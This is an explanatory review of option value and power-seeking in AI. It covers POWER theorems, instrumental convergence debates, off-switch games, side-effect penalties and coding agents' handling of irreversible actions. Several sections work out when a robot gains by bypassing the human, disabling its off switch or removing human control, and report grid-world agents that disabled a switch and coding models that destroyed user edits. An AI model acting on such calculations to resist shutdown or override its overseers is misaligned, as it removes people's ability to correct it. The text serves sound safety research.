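An agent picks the best policy for each reward function, and POWER averages the resulting values. It therefore has the form E[max], like the value of waiting with learning in the two-period model. The unknown reward function corresponds to the unknown fact θ, and leaving out R(s) is like leaving out the first-period benefit. In both cases, the remaining term is the average payoff of someone who chooses after learning.

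Quasi-option value then subtracts max E, the best average payoff the agent could expect without learning its rewards, but POWER subtracts nothing. If random rewards ran from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, a final state would have a POWER of 1.5 and still no option value. When rewards run from 0 to 1, max E is ½ at every state. Subtracting it from POWER gives a quasi-option value of zero for a final state, 1/6 for a choice of two and ¼ for a choice of three, and each further option adds less.

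In this calculation, the agent arrives in a state without knowing its rewards and learns them before its next choice. Turner and colleagues do not assume this. They mostly describe the distribution as the beliefs of someone unsure which reward function an agent has, and the agent may have known its rewards from the start.

### Three agents at the fork

Suppose each of the four final rewards is an independent random number between 0 and 1, as before, and the agent receives no earlier reward. Its best choice depends on when it learns these numbers.

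An informed agent knows all four rewards before it reaches the fork. It has nothing to learn, so the quasi-option value of going right is zero, and it heads for the highest reward. If the final state on the left is worth 0.9 and those on the right are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, it goes left. The agent's choice is uncertain only to an observer who does not know the rewards. For that observer, there is a ¾ chance that the agent will go right, because the highest reward is equally likely to be at any of the four final states and three of them are on the right.

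An agent that never learns its rewards expects a reward of ½ from every final state. Going right lets it choose among three final states, but it can't tell which has the highest reward, so it is indifferent between left and right.

A late learner finds out the rewards after the fork but before it chooses at the junction. Going left is worth ½ to it, and going right is worth ¾. Going right would be worth only ½ without this information, so its quasi-option value is ¼. The late learner always goes right, even when the best reward turns out to be on the left.

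The figure ¾ appears twice because the rewards range from 0 to 1. If they ranged from 0 to 10, the observer's probability would still be ¾, but the late learner would value right at 7.5 and left at 5.

A charge for going right makes the difference in behaviour clearer:

| Charge for going right | Agent that knows its rewards | Agent that never learns them | Agent that learns them after the fork |
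|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right with 75% probability | Indifferent | Right |
| 0.2 | Right with 55% probability | Left | Right |
| 0.3 | Right with 45% probability | Left | Left |

The percentages are again probabilities from an observer's point of view. An informed agent accepts the charge if the best reward on the right exceeds the best on the left by more than the charge. The late learner accepts any charge up to ¼.

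An agent that learns the rewards before the fork gets the highest of all four, which is 0.8 on average, while one that learns them after the fork averages 0.75 because it can no longer reach the final state on the left.

The valley's owner also learns something later. She knows her goal but not yet a fact about the land, so unknown rewards can represent uncertainty about the world as well as uncertainty about what to want. Turner's dissertation includes a model of uncertainty about what to want, in which a person tells an AI its objective only later, and until then the AI maximises its expected performance over the plausible objectives.

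### Why the number of states is a poor guide

Now suppose the three final states on the right always have the same reward, which is still a random number between 0 and 1. The agent can reach as many states as before, but learning the rewards no longer helps it choose between those states. Going right is worth ½ with or without learning, so the quasi-option value falls from ¼ to zero.

In less extreme cases, part of the option value remains. If two of the three states always have the same reward, the agent effectively chooses between two, and the quasi-option value is 1/6. If all three rewards are independent but lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the quasi-option value is only 0.05. The agent can reach three states in every case.

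The theorem remains true when the three rewards on the right are identical, because it also counts versions in which they are not. Moving the rewards around the four final states produces four versions, depending on which state has a reward of its own. In the original version, that state is on the left, and left and right have equal POWER. In each of the other three, one state on the right has a different reward from its neighbours, so right has a POWER of ⅔ and left has ½. Right therefore has more POWER in three of the four versions and less in none. But an agent that knows its three rewards on the right will always be identical is in the original version, where right has no more POWER than left.

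Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on this weakness. Turner and colleagues usually represent shutdown as a single final state, so most reshuffled reward functions favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces this state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. The agent can only do something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the structure of the agent's options elsewhere, and by the same theorem most reshuffled reward functions now favour entering it.

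The fork works the same way. If left led to nine final states with independent rewards, the informed agent's chance of going right would fall from ¾ to ¼. But if all nine shared a single reward, the chance would still be ¾.

Thorstad offers defenders of the theorem a choice. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which gives designers an easy way to make them harmless. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are nearly alike, but then they can no longer argue from the number of states. The second reply seems right, and it does not damage the case for option value, because the late learner compares the average best reward on each side, and adding copies of the same state does not change that. However, this comparison requires an assumption about how different the rewards are likely to be, which the method of counting reshuffled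 versions was meant to avoid.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is unknown

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an observer can predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, without knowing her desires. The observer treats every possible world as equally promising for Sia, and can infer nothing about how much she likes one world from how much she likes another. Sia has settled desires, so she is informed about her own goal.

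Gallow proves that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. At the fork, this applies if someone else picks the final state on the right at random. Going right is then worth the average of three rewards, which is as likely to be below the reward on the left as above it. The observer's probability that Sia goes right drops from ¾ to ½ because Sia no longer makes the later choice, even though going right can still lead to three states.

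Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. In his example, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. There are five prizes, and she must take the last one if she gets that far. She is 80 per cent likely to wait on the first day, because the best prize is equally likely to come on any of the five days. The bias appears whether she commits to a whole plan at the start or predicts what she will want at each later step.

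When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, she is also somewhat biased towards those that leave little to chance. An act with many possible outcomes usually has an expected value close to average, whereas an act with one known outcome is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's illustration, the probabilities of her choosing each of three acts are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. A flexible plan with unpredictable results may therefore gain from one bias and lose from the other.

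Thorstad argues that we can't predict what an agent will do from how many reshuffled versions of its rewards favour an action. He describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most reshuffled versions of its rewards would favour staying on, but the agent acts on its actual rewards, which favour shutdown. He compares it to a person who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options creates many more reshuffled versions that favour a crime, but doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one.

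The objection is sound for informed agents, like those in these examples. Whether an observer should expect such an agent to keep its options open depends on how it got its goal. Suppose training gives the highest reward to the state on the left nine times in ten, and otherwise leaves the rewards to chance. The probability that the agent goes right then falls from 75 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that this may be hard.

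The objection does not apply in the same way to a late learner, because its reason for going right does not involve reshuffling. Thorstad restates POWER using the agent's own uncertainty about its rewards. That would make the agent a late learner, since an uncertain agent can expect the average of the best values only if it learns which option is best before choosing. But the agent in his example already knows its rewards.

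### More choices, survival and control

An agent that favours having more choices does not necessarily favour staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. If her desires are sampled at random, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to many further choices. The observer also has no reason to think she dislikes death.

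A late learner with no particular dislike of death would also play. Staying alive has option value only if it leaves the agent a choice of outcomes. Suppose the safe option leads to one outcome, while an agent that plays a single round survives with probability ⅚, learns the rewards of two outcomes and then chooses between them. The safe option is worth ½. Playing is worth ⅚ × ⅔ + ⅙ × ½ = 0.64 if death counts as another outcome with an average reward of ½. If the agent knew that death was worth nothing, playing would still be worth 0.56.

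Gallow also argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because having it would help, though people often conflate the two claims. He would find a billion dollars useful but is unlikely to try to make it, because trying would take time and might fail. A larger menu of options also has drawbacks, since it takes longer to choose from and may cause resentment among those with fewer options. At the fork, such drawbacks have the same effect as the charge for going right, which is enough to stop the late learner if it exceeds ¼.

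Thorstad drew the same distinction in an earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and used it against Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. In his later paper, he adds that a catastrophe would require agents to pursue power so strongly that they permanently disempowered humanity. He observes that most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that arguments like Bostrom's first need an account of what it is to promote a goal.

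The theorems on POWER don't establish how much an agent would sacrifice for more options, because they only show which action is better. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Quasi-option value does put an amount on keeping options open, but calculating it requires knowing the agent's beliefs and what it can expect to learn.

One agent's power also need not reduce another's. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each could get any toppings by asking. Each therefore has complete power over the order. Once they want different things and stop deferring to each other, one person's power begins to limit the others'.

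### Comparing power without knowing the goal

Tarsney defends part of the case for instrumental convergence. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, and the observer assumes only that every outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, that any set of preferences is possible and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. Like Sia, the agent knows what it wants but may be uncertain about the world. It is also certain that its utilities will not change.

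He measures an agent's position by the prospects it can choose from, where a prospect gives each outcome a probability. If one position offers every prospect that another does, and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. Free information can enlarge the set of prospects in this way, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Being alive also offers at least the prospects that being dead does, if the agent can bring about the same results by doing nothing. This is compatible with Gallow's roulette example, where the agent chooses between a safe ending and a gamble, because neither includes all the prospects of the other.

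A stronger result holds when the set grows in every direction. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a 50 per cent chance, with the other two sharing the rest equally, and extra resources would raise that chance to 60 per cent. Tarsney proves that a random agent will almost certainly want such an improvement, and that it will accept a small sacrifice or risk to get it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, as the fork does. No prospect on the right includes the final state on the left, so one can compare the two sides only by relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. Tarsney finds that a random agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one, but not always more likely. In his counterexample, going up gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of ½, ⅓ and ⅙. Going down lets the agent choose between two prospects,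 one giving the same outcomes probabilities of ⅓, ½ and ⅙, and the other ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙. Down has more options, but an agent goes down only if it prefers B to A, which has a probability of ½.

If each outcome's value in this example is an independent random number between 0 and 1, going up is worth 0.5 to a late learner. Going down is worth about 0.53, because the late learner can choose the prospect with less of B if B turns out to be worse than A. It therefore always goes down, whereas someone observing an informed agent could only guess which way that agent would go. This is because the late learner's choice depends on the average gain from going down, while the observer's prediction depends on how often there is any gain. Turner and colleagues similarly warn that most reward functions can favour an action with less POWER, since POWER depends on averages.

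Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent is likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and make the other three equally likely. In the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of ½ and the others ⅙ each. An agent that likes every outcome except one should choose the first position, where it is certain to get something it likes, because in the second its chance is only ⅚. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is ½ instead of ⅓. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, an observer cannot say which position is more attractive.

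A late learner can always compare the two positions, because it has beliefs about how likely each pattern of values is. With four independent random values between 0 and 1, both positions are worth exactly 0.6. The learner would prefer the first if it expected to like most outcomes, and the second if it expected to like only one.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would attract almost any agent unless seeking it had serious downsides or the agent already had good prospects without it. He expects instrumental convergence to be less informative in a world with many competing agents, where no agent can hope to gain that much power.

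The size of this temptation for a late learner depends on the options it already has. Suppose it could gain a free choice among all four final states, worth 0.8 on average, by risking ending up with nothing. It should accept a risk of up to 37.5 per cent if it would otherwise have only the single state on the left, but no more than about 6 per cent if it could already choose among the three on the right.

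## Artificial agents that are unsure of their goal: models and simulations

The example of the late learner at the fork doesn't specify how the agent finds out its rewards before its last choice. An artificial agent might learn what it should do from the people it works for. If it expects to learn this way, it has a reason to let them correct it and a reason not to destroy anything they may later want. Researchers have studied the reason to accept correction mainly through games about an off switch, and the reason to avoid destruction mainly through simulated agents in small grid worlds.

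### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering a single action and a human who can switch it off. The robot tries to maximise the human's payoff, U, but does not know whether the action will help or harm her. It can act at once and bypass her, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

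If the human knows U and always chooses correctly, waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. The gain from waiting is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The agent's gain from waiting for the human is a quasi-option value, with U and 0 as the two payoffs to choose between. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action when U is negative. The gain from waiting is therefore 3.2, which equals the average harm the human prevents, 0.4 × 8.

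Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the gain, like any value of information, is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. Waiting does not reduce the payoff in their game, so the real option value is also 3.2. If asking the human caused a delay that reduced the payoff by more than 3.2, the robot would act without her.

The human's choice has to depend on what the action is worth. If she pressed the switch half the time at random, waiting would be worth only 1.4, and the robot would do better to bypass her. It would learn nothing about the action's value from her choice, so, like the agent at the fork that never learns its rewards, it could treat the average payoff as certain.

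### Overconfident robots and fallible humans

The robot gains less from waiting as it becomes surer that the action is good. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −8, and only the probability of harm changes. The last column shows how often the human could choose wrongly, by allowing a harmful action or blocking a good one, before the robot would do better to act without her.

| Probability of harm | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Gain | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
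|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.8 | 6 | 3.2 | 35% |
| 10% | 8.2 | 9 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 1% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

In the first row, waiting for a human who errs with probability e is worth 6(1 − e) − 3.2e, which exceeds 2.8 only if e is below about 35 per cent. In the last row, the robot has nothing to learn, so it is indifferent between waiting for the human and bypassing her if she never errs, and has a reason to bypass her if she might. This holds even if the robot's confidence is unjustified.

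People are more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a human whose probability of allowing the action, π(U), rises smoothly with its value. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is larger when the robot is less certain and when her choices depend more closely on U. For the action worth +10 or −8, this kind of human gives almost the same limit as before. Waiting stops being worthwhile when she would wrongly block the good action about 34 per cent of the time and wrongly allow the bad one about 37 per cent.

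*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. Making a robot as uncertain as possible is a poor way to secure deference, because the robot would then ignore what it knows about the human's wishes and be less useful to her. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

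*The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews later work by Smitha Milli and co-authors, who found a similar trade-off. When people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers and acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their orders literally.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, ask how the robot would form its beliefs. In their version, the human reveals some of her preferences, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate the rest. They prove that when her rationality is limited, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it tracks the uncertainty in its estimate. A system that produces a single best guess of her preferences, as standard neural networks do, is like the robot in the table's last row. They add that people who have to rank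 two options they cannot compare may answer differently each time. A robot trained on such answers could mistake the inconsistency for irrationality and have less reason to defer.

### When the robot knows things the human does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human who shares its goal.

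In one example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, while the robot knows whether its code is the older or the newer type. The four combinations are equally likely, and stopping the code gives a payoff of 0.

| Operating system | Payoff from running older code | Payoff from running newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
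| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the robot runs older code without asking and waits only when it has newer code. Older code does little harm on the wrong system, so the robot knows enough to run it without asking. If the robot could tell the human which code it had, she would know both the code and system versions, and the average payoff from always waiting would be 2.

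Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she does. Between these extremes, telling the human more, or the robot less, can make the robot defer less often. So can letting them communicate a limited amount. One reason is that the robot's decision to ask gives the human information. In the example, she can infer from it that the code is of the newer type.

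### Why option value can favour resisting shutdown

In these games, switching the robot off stops only one action, but a permanent shutdown also removes everything the robot could have done later, so it is an irreversible loss of options.

Suppose the robot considering the action worth +10 or −8 could also carry out later tasks worth 10, and the human judges only the present action. If the robot bypasses her, it expects 2.8 + 10 = 12.8. If it waits, it has a 0.6 probability of completing everything, worth 20, and otherwise gets nothing, so it expects 12. It should therefore bypass her, but it should wait if the later tasks are worth less than 8. If she could stop the harmful action and then turn the robot back on, waiting would be worth 16 and the robot would have no reason to resist being switched off.

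The value of learning can also give a robot a reason not to defer, if it has another way to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this important limitation of their game, in which the human is the only source of information. A robot might instead disable the switch, investigate and then decide. Waiting for a human who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 5.08, whereas resisting would be worth 5.54 if the robot could find out for itself with an error rate of 5 per cent. A robot that is unsure of its goal therefore defers only as long as it expects the human to be the better judge.

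In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates the incentive to remove human control for an agent that is certain of its goal. The agent earns r in every period and values each period at 99 per cent of the one before. If it leaves people in control, they shut it down with a probability of 1 per cent per period, and its expected future is worth about 50r. If it removes their control, at a cost C, its future is worth 99r − C. It therefore gains by removing their control if C is less than about 49r.

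This large incentive depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent's attempt always succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown, the agent would need a better than 51 per cent chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile, even at no cost. The second is that people shut the agent down at random, so it can learn nothing from them. The 49r is what the agent gains by staying in operation and includes no quasi-option value.

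A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a specific reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that Thornley assumes an agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which options it has, and that it cares about outcomes but not about whether anyone has tampered with its shutdown button. Such an agent will prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The robot in the off-switch game has a third prospect, in which the human stops only harmful actions, and it can be better than the other two.

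Since the value of information can favour deference or count against it, some researchers try to secure deference without relying on it. Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between operating for a long time and operating for a short time. Such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its goal. Benavoli and colleagues give a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no gain on the task could justify ignoring it.

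Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a robot five aims, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding lasting changes and completing the task. Nayebi weights them so that a lower aim cannot outweigh a higher one, and proves that the robot will wait for the human whatever each of them knows. Nayebi also proves that small errors in learning the five aims lead to only a small probability of failure.

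A fixed ranking makes the robot choose the worse option when the human is a poor enough judge. If she errs 40 per cent of the time in the earlier example, waiting is worth 2.32 and acting at once is worth 2.8, but this robot still waits. Nayebi also proves that an agent can be fully correctable and still do harm on average. He can guarantee a benefit only by assuming that the human presses the switch whenever she expects the action to be worse than stopping it.

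### Learning the real objective later

People sometimes correct an agent only after it has acted. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes reward design as a process in which designers write a reward function, watch what the agent does and then correct their mistakes. Correcting a factory robot's reward comes too late if the robot has already broken an expensive machine. Like the late learner, an agent that expects such corrections should avoid closing off goals that its designers may turn out to have.

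*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) uses the same model of a delayed objective as Turner's dissertation and shows that the agent should preserve its ability to achieve many plausible objectives until it learns the true one. Penalties for side effects approximate this behavior. An exact calculation would require a list of plausible objectives and their probabilities, which designers rarely have.

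Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write such penalties in the general form

task reward − β × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state)

The baseline is a state to compare with, such as the one the agent started in, and β is the weight of the penalty.

The simplest penalty depends only on whether the agent can still return to its starting state. It fails when the task itself requires an irreversible action. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette incurs the full penalty with the first egg, so setting fire to the kitchen afterward adds no penalty. Like a count of reachable states, this penalty does not reflect how much the agent gives up.

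### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' alternative depends on how much the agent closes off. They define the reachability of state y from state x as the largest attainable average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states s:

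(1/number of states) × Σ max[R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0]

The first test was a grid in which a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it will stay, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't return to the starting state. Suppose, with γ = 1, that the agent could reach 100 states before moving the box, 90 after pushing it aside and 30 after pushing it into the corner. A penalty for making the starting state unreachable is 1 in both cases, while the relative reachability penalty is 0.1 for pushing the box aside and 0.7 for pushing it into the corner. In the experiment, agents with relative reachability took the longer route, and those with the simpler penalty pushed the box into the corner.

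The choice of baseline mattered in two other tests. In one, set in a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a diner, who eats it. In the other, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it to destruction. The table shows how agents with a discounted relative reachability penalty behaved.

| Baseline state | Sushi on its way to a diner | Vase on its way to destruction |
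|---|---|---|
| Where the agent started | Takes the dish off the belt | Rescues the vase |
| Where things would be if the agent had never acted | Leaves the dish | Rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts it back |
| Where things would be if it had skipped only its latest action | Leaves the dish | Rescues the vase |

A penalty for side effects is measured against a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent keeps options open by preventing other people's irreversible choices. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent that saves a vase then breaks it, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues recommended comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, but this also has a weakness. If a car would crash whenever the agent stopped steering, the baseline always contains a crash, and the agent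 incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

They also tested agents that could disable an off switch before it stopped them from reaching a goal. No agent disabled it when the baseline was the starting state. With the second baseline, agents penalised only for losing options disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change did not. This is probably because an inactive agent would soon be off and have few options left, so an agent that stayed on had lost nothing by comparison. This is a small demonstration that an agent designed to preserve options can have a reason to resist shutdown.

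The good results are partly due to how Krakovna and colleagues chose β. For each test they tried eight values and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not observe. A designer who could measure those preferences would need the penalty much less. The method also compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds.

### Attainable utility preservation

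Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, it compares the best value V that the agent could achieve from the baseline state with the best it could achieve now:

(1/number of reward functions) × Σ |V(baseline) − V(current)|

The auxiliary reward functions need not resemble what the designer wants. In the original experiments, agents behaved cautiously even when these functions were random. Spilling paint in a factory, for example, makes many goals harder to achieve, so a random set of reward functions is likely to include some that the spill affects.

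The formula penalises gains as well as losses. A late learner would welcome extra options, but this penalty gives an agent a reason not to acquire them, which may prevent it from gathering power. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, this penalty and relative reachability both performed well with the third baseline, but both led agents to take the diner's sushi with the first. The researchers warn that penalising every change can also discourage the agent from making improvements that people would want.

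*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method on four tasks in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds based on John Conway's Game of Life. Patterns in these worlds grow and interact, so one careless step can have effects far away. With just one random auxiliary reward function, agents completed their tasks and avoided many side effects, with little extra computation. These results, though still from games, made the method look more practical than relative reachability.

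*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) changes both parts of the penalty. It allows other kinds of score in place of the auxiliary values, and it adjusts the weight β while the agent operates, which addresses the difficulty of choosing β in advance. The adjustment comes with a mathematical guarantee on how often the agent will violate the limit. Nayebi's fourth aim is a version of attainable utility preservation for an agent that is unsure what state the world is in.

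*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the method protects the agent's own options. A robot that locks a door and keeps the key can do everything it could do before, but the owner can no longer get in. The paper instead gives priority to a constraint on harm to the person in the agent's care, and lets the agent pursue other objectives only within that constraint.

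### Rewards for future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derived a similar rule by assuming that the agent will later receive another task in the same environment. The agent does not yet know the task, and every state is equally likely to be its goal. The agent receives an extra reward proportional to the average of γ^N over these possible goals, where N is the number of steps it would need to reach each one. This reward is close to a late learner's value of waiting, with the next task as the unknown fact.

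Again the agent has a reason to stop other people from closing options, because it treats their decisions as its own option to wait. Suppose a situation will change irreversibly unless the agent intervenes, and the agent can still allow the change later if it does. Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent will block the change unless future tasks in the changed situation are much more likely than tasks in the present one, at least 100 times as likely when the discount factor is 0.99.

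Their remedy is to specify a default policy, such as doing nothing, and imagine a second agent that follows it. The first agent then gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the second could also have completed it. In the restaurant, the diner would have eaten the sushi by default, so an agent that takes the dish gains no credit for keeping it available. They prove that this rule removes the incentive to interfere in environments without chance events.

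The table shows the average number of unwanted actions per episode. In the coin puzzles, the agent could reach coins faster by pushing boxes into places where it could not retrieve them.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck in corner | Two-box coin puzzle | Three-box coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
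| For future tasks, no default policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| For future tasks, with default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method avoided every unwanted action but ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. The neural network could handle that puzzle, but its agents still left about one box stuck per episode. Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β that still let the agent complete its task, or nearly complete it with the neural network. This test is fairer than the 2018 one because they chose β without using the designer's hidden preferences.

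They also changed their recommended baseline to one that follows the default policy from the beginning, as in the second baseline of the earlier tests. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the baseline restarts at every step, the broken vase becomes the default once the door is open, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

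Agents using that baseline rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt. Without chance events, the new reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so this problem may return. The 2020 experiments did not test for it, since their vase only stood in the agent's path. Someone must also specify the method's default policy, which is difficult when doing nothing is dangerous.

### Learning what can be undone

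All these penalties require the agent to estimate what it could still reach or achieve. Reversibility-aware reinforcement learning, introduced in 2021, estimates whether an action can be undone from the order in which events usually happen. If an agent often sees a whole vase before a broken one but never the reverse, breaking the vase is probably irreversible.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes how an agent can learn which transitions are hard to reverse. The agent records pairs of states that occur within a limited number of steps of each other and trains a classifier to predict which comes first. Nobody has to mark actions as safe or dangerous. The agent can then avoid transitions that the classifier labels as hard to reverse. The paper also uses a reversibility classifier to detect when an agent is stuck in a state it cannot leave, so that a person can intervene.

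*Learning to Undo* (2025) describes several weaknesses in the method. The classifier looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can miss a long route back. If an agent needs 200 steps to get round to the other side of a closed door, a classifier that looks 50 steps ahead will treat closing the door as irreversible. The agent also uses one threshold for every situation, and designers have to adjust it for each new environment. Learning by observation can also make an action look irreversible merely because the agent has never had a reason to undo it.

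*Learning to Undo* replaces the classifier with a running estimate of how often the agent returns to an earlier state within a chosen number of steps. It also rolls the agent back to an earlier state after a bad move. This keeps mistakes from spoiling what the agent learns next, but it works only where the earlier state can be restored. That is usually possible in a simulator, but a factory robot cannot restore a broken machine.

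Many robots have to learn without a person resetting the environment after each attempt. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of learning that treats the environment's reversibility as a separate dimension. Even a perfect estimate of reversibility would settle only part of the agent's decision, because the agent would still not know whether anyone will later want what it is about to destroy.

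## How language-model agents handle irreversible actions

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it produces can run a command, change a file or send an email. Unlike the simulated agents in small grid worlds, it usually has no explicit penalty for closing off options. Whether it avoids irreversible actions depends on its training, its instructions and what its tools allow.

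A language-model agent may be careful with irreversible actions because it has an incentive to preserve options. The robot in the off-switch game, for example, waits because it expects the human's decision to improve the outcome. An agent may also be careful out of a habit that training rewarded, even when it gains nothing by it. Incentives and habits can also produce careless actions, as can mistakes, where a command does something the agent did not plan. An agent with an incentive to preserve options should be careful in unfamiliar situations too, whereas a habit may not carry over to them.

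### Tests of whether coding agents preserve data

A simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to delete work its user wanted to keep. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, notes that such models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place.

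OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four models on two kinds of task, where a perfect score is 1. In one, the agent has to avoid destroying the user's changes while it works. In the other, it has to undo its own changes after a long session but keep the user's.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own work perfectly | Preserved the user's work while undoing its own |
|---|---|---|---|
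| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the task that resembled its new training but got worse on the clean-up task, which required it to undo only its own work. If it had learned a general reason to protect whatever the user might want later, it should have improved on both. It seems more likely that it learned a narrow habit, although the models may differ in other ways that affect the scores. OpenAI later trained its agents on the clean-up task as well, and GPT-5.5 did much better on it.

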